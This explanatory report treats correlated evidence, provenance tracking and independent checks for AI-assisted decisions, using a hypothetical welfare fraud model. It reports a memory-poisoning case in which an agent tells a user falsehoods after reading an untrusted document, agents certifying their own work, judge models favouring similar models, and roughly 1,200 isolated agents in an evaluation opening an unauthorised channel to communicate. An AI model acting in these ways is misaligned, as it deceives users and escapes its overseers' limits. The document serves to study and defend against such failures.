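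The offices can avoid this by leaving held cases where they are, with a safe default for payments, until a team has room. They can also reduce the load early, for example by delaying low-value debt cases while they continue to check suspended payments, just as a grid operator can cut a small amount of demand before the last major line disconnects. Reducing the load this way works only if someone has decided beforehand which cases can wait.

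A stop should also cover every route through which a decision can take effect. If the welfare office blocks a suspension in its payment system, an AI agent that can also request it through the housing office may do that instead, much as a seller in 2010 could use another exchange. The offices should notify each other of holds automatically. A phone call worked for CME, but it left a gap of about a minute, and AI systems can make many decisions in that time.

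When one office's breaker trips, sending connected offices a shared message about which decisions to hold is safer than shutting them all down. If the welfare office trips, the tax office needs to hold only decisions that depend on the suspect flags. If the tax office stopped all its work each time, a false trip would spread just as an error does.

The magnet effect depends on people or agents who know about a threshold and have a reason to act before it is reached. A broken wage feed can't produce the effect, but staff might. Suppose the usual 495 flags are on their way, and caseworkers worry that a hold would block their urgent cases for a week. If they bring forward 110 flags from the next day, the total reaches 605 and trips the breaker, which is set at 600. The threshold has then caused the trip, because the usual 495 flags would not have reached it.

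A short hold and a separate route for urgent cases would remove most of the reason to rush. The office could also hide the running total from people who submit flags. AI agents that trade or compete for limited services could respond to a known threshold faster than caseworkers, so the market evidence is more relevant to them, though they may not behave like the traders of March 2020.

Market pauses offer little guidance on how long to suspend a wrong decision. Five seconds was enough for trading programs to send new orders, and 15 minutes gives people time to read the news and change their minds. In both cases, the traders affected by the pause supply what the market needs to restart, whereas the welfare office can't restart until its staff check the cases and repair the feed.

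The largest difference is the speed of measurement. The market-wide breaker uses an index updated every second, and a relay measures current and voltage almost continuously. The welfare office can count its flags that quickly, but a breaker based on its daily audit will always open later than one based on a price.

The market measurement is also easier because nobody has to decide whether the price is wrong before trading halts. In March 2020, investors were reacting to real news about a pandemic, and the breaker stopped trading because prices had fallen 7%, whether or not the fall was justified. Likewise, exceeding a limit of 600 flags in a day can show that the day is unusual but not that the flags are false.

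The counter that Knight lacked is a better model for AI systems that handle quantities. The welfare office can automatically block a debt larger than all the benefits a claimant has received, or a second recovery of a debt already paid. It can also compare the total wages in each day's file with totals reported by employers. If the employers' totals don't come from the same file, that comparison could detect the faulty feed before the model scores a claim. It would not detect an error that moves wages from one claimant to another, because the total would stay the same.

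## How much repeated evidence is worth

Whether two sources are separate also decides how much a second report should change a caseworker's mind. Probability theory puts numbers on the difference.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be fraudulent or honest, and two files both point to fraud. Each file points to fraud for 70% of fraudulent claims and 30% of honest ones.

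The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the claim is fraudulent, divided by how often it appears when the claim is honest. For one of these files it is 70/30, or 2.33.

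The first file raises the odds of fraud from 1 to 2.33, a 70% chance. If the second file is independent, it multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, to 5.44, an 84.5% chance. If the second file is a copy of the first, it would point to fraud whether or not the claimant was honest, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 70%.

Real claims at the welfare office don't start from even odds, because only 5% are fraudulent.

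| Files that point to fraud | Chance of fraud if the files are independent | Chance of fraud if all copy one wage record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 22% | 11% |
| 3 | 40% | 11% |
| 4 | 61% | 11% |
| 5 | 78% | 11% |

A caseworker who mistakes five copies of one finding for five separate findings will think the claimant is probably a fraudster, when there is an 89% chance that the claimant is honest.

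Counting repeated evidence as independent causes a larger error when the source is more accurate. On an ordinary day, the office's model flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 80 and gives an 81% chance of fraud. If the tax and housing offices repeat the flag and the caseworker counts all three as independent, the chance appears to be over 99.99%. On the day of the faulty wage feed, the true chance is 41%, so the caseworker would be almost certain of fraud when the claimant is more likely to be honest.

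### Why reading the reports is not enough

Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method can always recognise copies from the reports alone, so the caseworker may still miss some after reading the files closely.

The proof compares two situations like those above. Two reports with accuracy p agree, starting from even odds. If one copies the other, the right belief is p. If they are independent, the right belief is

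p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

With p at 0.7, these are 70% and 84.5%. The reports look identical in both situations, so a fixed rule has to give the same answer in both. That answer will be off by at least half the gap, about 7 percentage points, in one of them. This holds even when the rule is given the reports' accuracy, and choosing an answer at random does no better on average.

Knowing how common copying is helps a little. Suppose half of all second files are copies. A copy always agrees with the first file, while an independent file often doesn't, so agreement makes copying more likely. If both files point to fraud, there is a 63% chance that the second is a copy, and the best single estimate of the chance of fraud is 75%. That estimate is right on average, but it is too high when the second file is a copy and too low when it is a separate finding. To do better, the caseworker has to know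 where each file came from.

Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to the reports already held. The term comes from the Sybil attack, in which one member of a computer network poses as many members, but an epistemic Sybil can arise without any intent to deceive.

### Reports that partly overlap

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Suppose several clerks read the same badly printed wage slip. Each may misread it in a different way, and averaging their readings reduces those errors. But averaging can't correct an error in the slip itself, because all the readings share it.

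Let σ² be the variance (the average squared error) of the slip, and ν² the variance that each clerk's reading adds. If the clerks misread independently, the average of m readings has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/m.

Suppose the slip is typically off by $40 and each reading by another $30. A single reading is then typically off by $50, because 40² + 30² = 50². The average of nine readings is off by about $41, and even a thousand readings cannot bring the error below $40. Averaging nine separate slips, each read once, would bring the error down to about $17.

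The correlation ρ (rho) between two readings' errors is the share of each reading's error variance that comes from the common source:

ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

In this example it is 1,600/2,500, or 0.64. The effective number of reports, the number of independent reports that would carry as much information, is

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

Nine clerks reading the same slip therefore provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent readings. As the number of clerks, m, grows, the effective number of readings approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.6 here.

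| Correlation ρ | Worth of 5 reports | Worth of 32 reports | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory. Summarising, translating or criticising a document cannot create information about the world that the document didn't contain. A second reading can still be useful, because it may bring out something the first reader missed. If an AI model adds knowledge from its training when it rewrites a report, the training data is a further source.

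The formula is exact when errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports is equally correlated. For yes-or-no files, it can overstate the evidence. Suppose the base rate of fraud is 5% and five files all point to fraud. In a third of all cases the five files copy one record, and otherwise they are independent. The correlation is then one third, so the effective number of independent files is 2.1. This gives a 24% chance of fraud, but the correct figure is 15%. The formula doesn't account for the higher chance that files are copies when all five agree.

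### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. The companies were invented so that the model could not know the answers from its training. A memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter, so the model had to work out the total. Like the wage slip, each memo was somewhat wrong about the true figure.

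Bara combined the estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report per company, the interval contained the true figure for 94.0% of 300 companies. With 32 reports from the same memo that were treated as independent, it contained the true figure for only 26.3%. The additional reports made the interval much narrower without bringing the estimate much closer to the truth.

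The problem was the shared memo, not the number of reports. The interval was right for 40.0% of companies when all 16 reports came from one memo, and for 92.7% when each report came from a separate memo. The second rate was the same as with a method that corrected for shared memos.

That method used the formula for a common source. With up to 32 reports from one memo, its interval contained the true revenue for 85% to 94% of companies, much better but still too low. The method assumed that the model's reading errors were independent, but the model tended to misread the same memo in the same way. Bara estimated the correlation between these errors at 0.719.

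If that correlation is γ (gamma), the error variance can never fall below

σ² + γν².

Based on the experiment's figures, a shared memo alone would make any number of reports worth at most about three independent ones. The repeated misreadings lower that limit to about 1.2. If the welfare office replaced its clerks with repeated runs of one AI model that had the same tendency to repeat misreadings, the smallest possible error for the wage slip would rise from $40 to about $47.

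Correcting for both kinds of overlap brought the share of correct intervals back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara tried this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, so the result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. However, the correlation came from 100 separate companies, so Bara did not simply fit it to the results.

### Grouping reports by wording

A system without records of origin could try to remove duplicates by grouping reports that sound alike and counting each group once. Bara tested this on 200 companies with four reports each. Each company's reports came from either one memo or four. A program then replaced the explanations so that the reports sounded either similar or different, without changing the revenue estimates.

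Different wording increased the average number of groups by 1.43. Using four memos instead of one increased it by only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the software was detecting style rather than origin.

Changing the similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. At every setting, the software either merged at least about 85% of the similar-sounding pairs from different memos or separated at least about 85% of the different-sounding pairs from the same memo. Such software could miss the shared source if the tax and housing offices each happened to describe the welfare office's flag in their own words.

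Bara designed the replacement text as a stress test, and all the experiments used one small model, one kind of task and artificial memos. The experiments are good evidence that these failures can be severe, but they don't show how common the failures are in working systems.

### Asking different models

One possible remedy for a model that repeats its own misreadings is to ask several different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people.

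The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but choosing the best model requires knowing the right answers.

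Unanimous answers were also much less reliable than they looked. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers, or 9.1%, were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.456.

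Some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the majority of 100 people isn't always right, especially about ambiguous sentences. But that doesn't explain most of the result. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 in a separate test with fixed correct answers.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply Kohli's result to audits of AI agents. They combine it with the beta factor, a measure from reliability engineering for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In their model, a fault escapes k reviewers with probability

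c + (1 − c)qᵏ,

where c is the chance of a shared failure that affects them all, and q is the chance that a reviewer misses the fault for its own reasons. Additional reviewers reduce the second term but never touch c.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults, and half of those misses have a shared cause. Three reviewers together still miss about 10% of faults, and so do thirty. Two fully independent reviewers with the same 20% miss rate would miss only 4%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose their model's values rather than measuring them. They acknowledge that reviewers with no shared parts can still miss the same hard cases, so the 4% is a best case.

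### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure this overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that accurate models agree often because both are usually right. If two models make errors independently and each is right 90% of the time, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% if each is right half the time.

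An existing measure, error consistency, removes this effect:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models that were each 90% accurate were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by treating two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every answer instead of only its top choice.

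Using this measure, the researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But in a multiple-choice version of the test, where the researchers knew the answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

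Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. If the trend Goel and colleagues found has continued, newer models will share more of their mistakes, so a panel's error correlation needs to be remeasured whenever its members change.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment and coding agents

Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. This works very well if the programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

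They did not have to copy from one another for this to happen, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an established model of this effect. Let a and b be the chances that two checks make a mistake on a particular case. Across all cases,

chance that both are wrong = average a × average b + Cov(a, b).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when both checks are more likely to err on the same cases. Suppose each check is wrong on 1% of easy claims and 19% of hard ones, and half of all claims are hard. Each is then wrong on 10% of claims overall, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of claims. Instead, both are wrong on 1.8%, even if they share no data or staff.

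Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI coding agents. They requested 69 programs, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. An entry test of 200 cases left 48 programs, which they then ran on a million more cases.

At least two programs failed on each of 429 cases, compared with about 115 such cases expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different languages didn't reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

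Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures in the million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming is useful with coding agents. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting is good at removing that kind of isolated fault. Voting did little about the shared mistake, as the group at the 95th percentile still failed on 419 cases, compared with 429 for the single program at that percentile. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 cases instead of 131.

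That experiment used a single programming task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. On average, voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt.

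These results show that using different models is a partial remedy, because a majority vote can remove a mistake peculiar to one model but not a mistake that most of them make.

### Measuring the overlap

The accuracy of the effective number of reports depends on the correlation used to calculate it. Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, warn that the formula doesn't apply directly when that correlation is unknown. The welfare office would first have to measure the correlation on claims where staff have established the truth.

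Ghanem proposes a practical measure of whether two checks fail independently. It divides the rate at which one check misses the other's mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checks tend to fail together.

The office could make a similar comparison between its fraud model and a second check that wrongly flags 1% of honest claims. If their errors were independent, the second check would repeat only about one of the model's 95 wrong flags on an ordinary day. If staff find that it repeats 30, it is about 30 times as likely to be wrong on claims the model wrongly flagged as on honest claims in general.

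This makes agreement between the two checks weaker evidence. If the second check also confirms 320 of the model's 400 correct flags, both checks flag 350 claims, of which 30 (8.6%) are honest. If the checks were independent, about 0.3% would be honest. Agreement is still useful, since 19% of the model's flags are wrong without a second check, but it no longer justifies near-certainty.

A ratio measured on ordinary days can also stop being accurate without warning. Two checks that read wage records from the same feed may misjudge different claims while the feed works, but the same claims when it fails. A record showing that both checks use the same feed would reveal this risk, which would not show up in months of good results.

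## Keeping evidence streams apart in practice

A file's wording is not a reliable sign of whether it is a copy, so the welfare office has to record where each item came from when it arrives.

### Recording where each item came from

For each item, the office records its evidence root, the steps that changed it, and the AI models that read or wrote it. PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for such records. It describes entities (such as a wage record or a flag), activities (such as scoring a claim) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible for an activity). It also has terms for the links between them, such as "was derived from". If the welfare, tax and housing offices all use these terms, a program can follow an entry in the housing file back to the wage record.

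| Item | Derived from | Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage record | Nothing earlier (root) | Reporting the wages | Employer |
| Model's flag | Wage record | Scoring the claim | Fraud model |
| Housing office's entry | Model's flag | Copying the flag into the file | Housing clerk |
| Case summary | Wage record, flag, bank statement | Summarising the file | Language model |

The last row needs care because the sources that an AI-written summary cites may not be the ones that shaped it. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) studied a small language model that answered questions from ten retrieved passages and cited its sources. In one example, the researchers regenerated the answer with each passage removed in turn. One of the cited passages had little influence on the answer, while seven uncited passages affected it.

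The figure of seven is not very reliable, because the cut-off adjusts to each example so that roughly half the passages count as influential. Faizan and Alharthi also did not measure influence across their full set of 7,405 questions. But even one such example shows that a list of citations can omit material that went into an answer. The office should therefore list every document the model received as a possible root of its summary.

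### Storing observations apart from conclusions

If payslips, model flags and AI-written summaries are all kept in one file, a guess can gradually come to be treated as a fact. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, describe how this could happen to an AI agent with a long-term memory. The agent reads an untrusted document claiming that the user likes to share data publicly. Its software condenses the claim into a user profile, and in a later session the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

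To prevent this, He and Yu give every stored item a role. The roles fall into three groups.

| Group | What belongs in it | Example at the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Direct observations, and reports from an identified sender | A signed message from the tax office |
| Derived | Calculations, interpretations and beliefs, with links to their sources | A caseworker's finding |
| Unverified | A model's general knowledge, its uncertain interpretations, unchecked search results | The fraud model's flag |

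An item that depends on anything unverified can never become a grounded record. A report's source also limits what the report can support. A signed message from the tax office is evidence that the office reported a suspicion, but it is not an observation of fraud.

The welfare office can keep two stores, one for wage records, payslips and bank statements, and one for flags, summaries and findings. AI models may read the first store but not write to it. A caseworker's finding stays in the second store, with a link to the flag that prompted it. If the tax office later returns the finding marked "confirmed", staff can still trace it to the original wage record.

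Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues for a similar separation between an AI agent's actions and the evidence about them. If a coding agent writes a software fix and its tests, summarises the results and judges them good enough, it is certifying its own work. The welfare office should therefore keep its logs and audit samples, like its circuit breaker, out of the fraud model's control.

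He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases that they wrote by hand. The rules released none of the 19 statements that should not have been released without qualification, and all five that had proper support. A simpler rule based on source tags released 18 of the 19. The test involved no language model, search system or complete provenance graph. It shows that the rules do what He and Yu intended on tidy examples, but not how well a working agent would follow them.

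### Counting roots instead of files

With origins on record, a program can check whether two items are independent. He and Yu start from the set of roots behind each item, leaving out any root that fails the system's checks on its origin. If R(u) and R(v) are the sets for items u and v, the items are independent only if

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

In words, each item must have at least one known root, and the two items must have none in common.

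In the earlier example, five files on a claimant all copied one wage record, so they count as one and the chance of fraud is 11%. Real files are more likely to have mixed origins, such as these.

| File | Recorded roots |
|---|---|
| Model's flag | Wage record |
| Tax office's entry | Wage record |
| AI-written case summary | Wage record, bank statement |
| Bank-records check | Bank statement |
| Housing office's entry | None, because a clerk retyped it without noting the source |

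Only the wage record and the bank statement count as separate evidence. The tax office's entry repeats the wage record, and the summary draws on both roots without adding another. If evidence from each root is as strong as one of the earlier files, the chance of fraud is 22%, compared with 78% if the caseworker counts five separate findings.

The housing office's entry shows why the rule requires a known root. The clerk had copied the model's flag, but the entry's set of roots was empty, so it didn't overlap with any other source's. Without the requirement, the entry would count as a third independent source and raise the estimated chance of fraud to 40%.

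The rule can be too strict. Suppose two investigators both read the wage record, then one checks bank deposits and the other visits the claimant's workplace. Their reports fail the test because they share a root, even though each contains new information. The office can keep that information by listing the three roots and judging what each adds.

It can also be too lenient because it compares only roots. One AI model may misread separate documents in the same way, so the office also needs a list of the models that handled each item. For this reason, Bara warns against treating a record of ancestry as a measure of evidential weight.

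The same records help staff decide which conclusions to recall when they withdraw a source. Under He and Yu's rules, a conclusion stands only if at least one complete set of supporting evidence remains. For example, if the office withdraws a faulty wage record, a finding on the claimant above stands only if the bank statement justifies it on its own.

### Recording judgements before showing other opinions

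Separate records are of limited use if one assessor's opinion influences the next assessor's. The second opinion then partly reflects the first, even if the two assessors examined different documents.

Forensic scientists can limit this effect with a method called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies and documents the crime scene evidence before seeing any reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprint. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) explains that an examiner who sees the suspect's print first may start looking for its features in an unclear print from the scene. Dror also argues that good intentions and experience do not protect against this, so the procedure has to control what people see.

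An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of expert work. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should receive only information relevant to their task and should always begin with the actual evidence. They should then receive the rest in order, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

Experiments with AI suggestions show why the order matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested scores that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

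| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, and a product that was wrong on 30% of scans might soon lose its users' trust. Still, even very experienced readers did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Experience protected readers better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

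A suggestion can influence people even if it contains no information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. Participants judged a face as more similar to the criminal's when told that the software had given it a high similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. None of the three was the criminal, but 74% of participants in this task picked one. Randomly assigned claims about a person's criminal past had a similar effect.

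If people record a judgement before seeing the AI's view, researchers can measure how much that view changes their minds. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports such a test with readers of X-ray images. After they saw the AI's feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6.

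On these figures, seeing the feedback improves accuracy overall if the AI is right on more than about 26% of images (42% for students), so there is little reason to hide a reasonably good model's feedback permanently. The delay is meant to preserve one judgement that the model did not influence.

Controlling the order of information cannot solve every problem, as *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* shows. Its participants decided how a person with a single gunshot wound had died. They changed their initial conclusions from the autopsy to fit the background information, whatever order they received it in. This may have been reasonable, because an autopsy may reveal little about who fired the gun. But a final judgement can then depend almost entirely on the later information, and only the recorded first judgement shows what the assessor concluded from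 the autopsy.

At the welfare office, a second assessor could first review the claim, payslips and bank statements without seeing the model's flag, its score or the entries from other offices. The assessor would record a judgement, which the software would lock before revealing the flag. The assessor could then change the judgement but would have to name the evidence that justifies the change.

The reason for a changed judgement matters because not every change reflects new evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists, found that some changed a mammogram score because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When trainees changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. At the welfare office, a missed payment on a bank statement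 would be new evidence, but the flag alone would not. A judgement that changes because of the flag should also take on the flag's root, so that nobody counts it as separate support.

The office also has to hide from second assessors which claims the model flagged. If they receive only flagged claims, they can infer that any claim in their queue was flagged. Mixing in unflagged claims solves this and gives the office a chance to find fraud that the model missed, although it takes more staff time.

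### Choosing and grading independent checks

Even assessors who never see each other's opinions can make the same mistake if they depend on the same tools. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them record their assessments before seeing each other's. This proposal is untested, and Kohli's results suggest that buying models from different companies may help very little.

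Differences in data and method may matter more. Dykstra points out that two models with the same prompts, tools, data sources and organisational incentives provide redundancy without real separation. A better check on an AI-written software fix might use older tests that the agent cannot edit, or a reviewer whose task is to prove the fix wrong. The welfare office's bank-records check has a similar advantage over a second model reading the wage file.

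Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading a checker's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales, which cover shared components, control and evidence. Shared components are those the checker has in common with the system under review, such as the model, data connections and hosting. On this scale, a reviewer built on the same model scores 0, and a person who repeats the check by hand scores 3.

| Grade | Who controls the checker | How well the evidence resists tampering |
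|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team that runs the system | It is only the AI system's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | The AI system cannot alter it, but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited body pays | Later changes would be detectable |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | Fabrication before the record enters the log would also be detectable |

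The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Suppose an outside body, with its own funding and rights of access, sends a person to check claims by hand. This check earns 3 for control and 3 for shared components. But if the person works from logs that the welfare office could edit, the check earns 1 for evidence and therefore 1 overall.

A single number does not show why a grade is low, so the office should keep all three. It should also follow Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule that unknown does not mean independent. If a supplier will not reveal which model its fraud checker uses, the office cannot assume that the supplier's model differs from its own.

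### How provenance records fail

Two root sets can look separate because nobody traced them back far enough. A payslip and a wage record are different documents, but the same payroll software may have produced both. The payslip can still reveal a fault that arose later, in the welfare office's wage feed, but not an error in the payroll software itself. Staff therefore need to ask outside suppliers where their data came from and judge independence separately for each kind of fault.

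Someone may also falsify an origin, for example by planting the same false claim on several websites so that each looks like a separate source. Digital signatures help show who sent a record and whether anyone changed it afterwards, but not whether the sender was right or whether two senders had separate information.

A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements from a register of 3,413 public web addresses, 82 of which were left out because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software stopped exactly at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a record would be valid, but the record would cover only the start of the page. They therefore want each important record to include a note of whether the reading finished, what population the record came from and what it left out. With such a note on a wage file,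 staff would know if the last 2,000 claimants were missing.

AI models also create a gap in provenance when they add knowledge from their training. A case summary might state that a claimant's employer often pays in cash, although none of the documents mentions it. The claim could be true, but it has no recorded source. Staff should mark it as a hypothesis and look for a document that supports it.

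Invented citations are harder to notice because they look like original sources. Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that such errors gain legitimacy as professionals reuse them. In one of his examples, a White House health commission published a report in May 2025 with fabricated sources, which AI tools had probably generated, and later released a revised version. In another, the journal PLOS ONE retracted an article after finding 18 references it could not verify. Haber also cites a database that listed 979 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by 1 March 2026.

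These examples are good evidence that invented sources enter official and professional documents. They are weaker evidence for the later stages of Haber's argument, in which other authors repeat the errors until nobody can tell them from real knowledge. But the office can easily reduce the risk at the point of entry by refusing to count a document as a root until someone has opened it and checked that it supports the claim.

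Limits on access can also fail. Törnberg describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work in isolation during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The systems' permissions therefore have to enforce the separation, since an instruction not to share information is not enough, and staff need to look for communication routes that nobody planned.

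### When models trust a source label

Good provenance records may not help if an AI model decides how much weight to give them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studied how 12 models respond when an outside source proposes an answer. In one example, the model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator wrongly reports 137.

Kawada and Kellis compare how likely the model thinks the proposed answer is before and after the report. In a simplified form, their model is

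log(new odds) = w × log(old odds) + effect of the report.

Here the odds are those of the proposed answer against the correct one. A rational model would give its previous view full weight (w = 1). On arithmetic questions, the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model considers 127 nine times as likely as 137. With a weight of 0.4 on that previous view, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 2.4 before the calculator's report has any further effect. The models gave their previous view less weight when a number was labelled as coming from a tool than when the same number was labelled as coming from a user. Kawada and Kellis also found that a model can give extra authority to a claimed source, which would make a false label useful to an attacker.

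Asking the model to check the answer is not a reliable remedy. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer in a separate check still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases.

The office should therefore use ordinary software to verify origins and count roots. The software can hold back an item that fails the check, so the model never receives it as evidence. A written instruction to ignore unverified sources would depend on the same judgement that failed in these experiments.

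### Isolation and mutual correction

The main objection to keeping assessors apart is that they can no longer correct each other. A housing officer may know that a local employer has just changed its payroll system, and telling a caseworker could prevent a wrong finding. Preventing such exchanges may cause more errors than it avoids.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appears to provide strong evidence for this objection. It compares single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. One of its measures, "error amplification", uses execution logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause.

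| Arrangement | Contact between agents | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None needed | 1.0 |
| Central coordinator | Only with the coordinator | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and some direct contact | With the coordinator and some other agents | 5.1 |
| No coordinator | Every agent with every other | 7.8 |
| Isolated agents | None | 17.2 |

Isolated teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average, compared with 46.6% for single agents, so they failed about 1.2 times as often. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that isolated teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, error amplification no longer had a statistically significant relationship with performance.

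The results also varied by task. In financial analysis, isolated teams scored 57% higher than single agents, and teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, isolated teams scored 70% lower than single agents, and coordinated teams scored 50% lower. On command-line computer tasks, isolated teams did slightly better than single agents, while coordinated teams did 19% worse. The command-line comparison used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

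In the isolated teams, a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so an error by any one agent could go straight into the result. This setup tests isolation without later comparison, but provenance separation allows assessors to compare their judgements after reaching them separately.

The difference is large for the welfare office's fraud model and the independent bank-records check on an ordinary day.

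| How the office uses the two checks | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on a flag from either check | 480 | 189 |
| Acts only if both checks agree | 320 | 1 |

Joining the results nearly doubles the number of wrong flags. Comparing them almost eliminates wrong flags but misses more fraud. It also identifies about 348 claims on which the checks disagree, which staff can investigate using further evidence.

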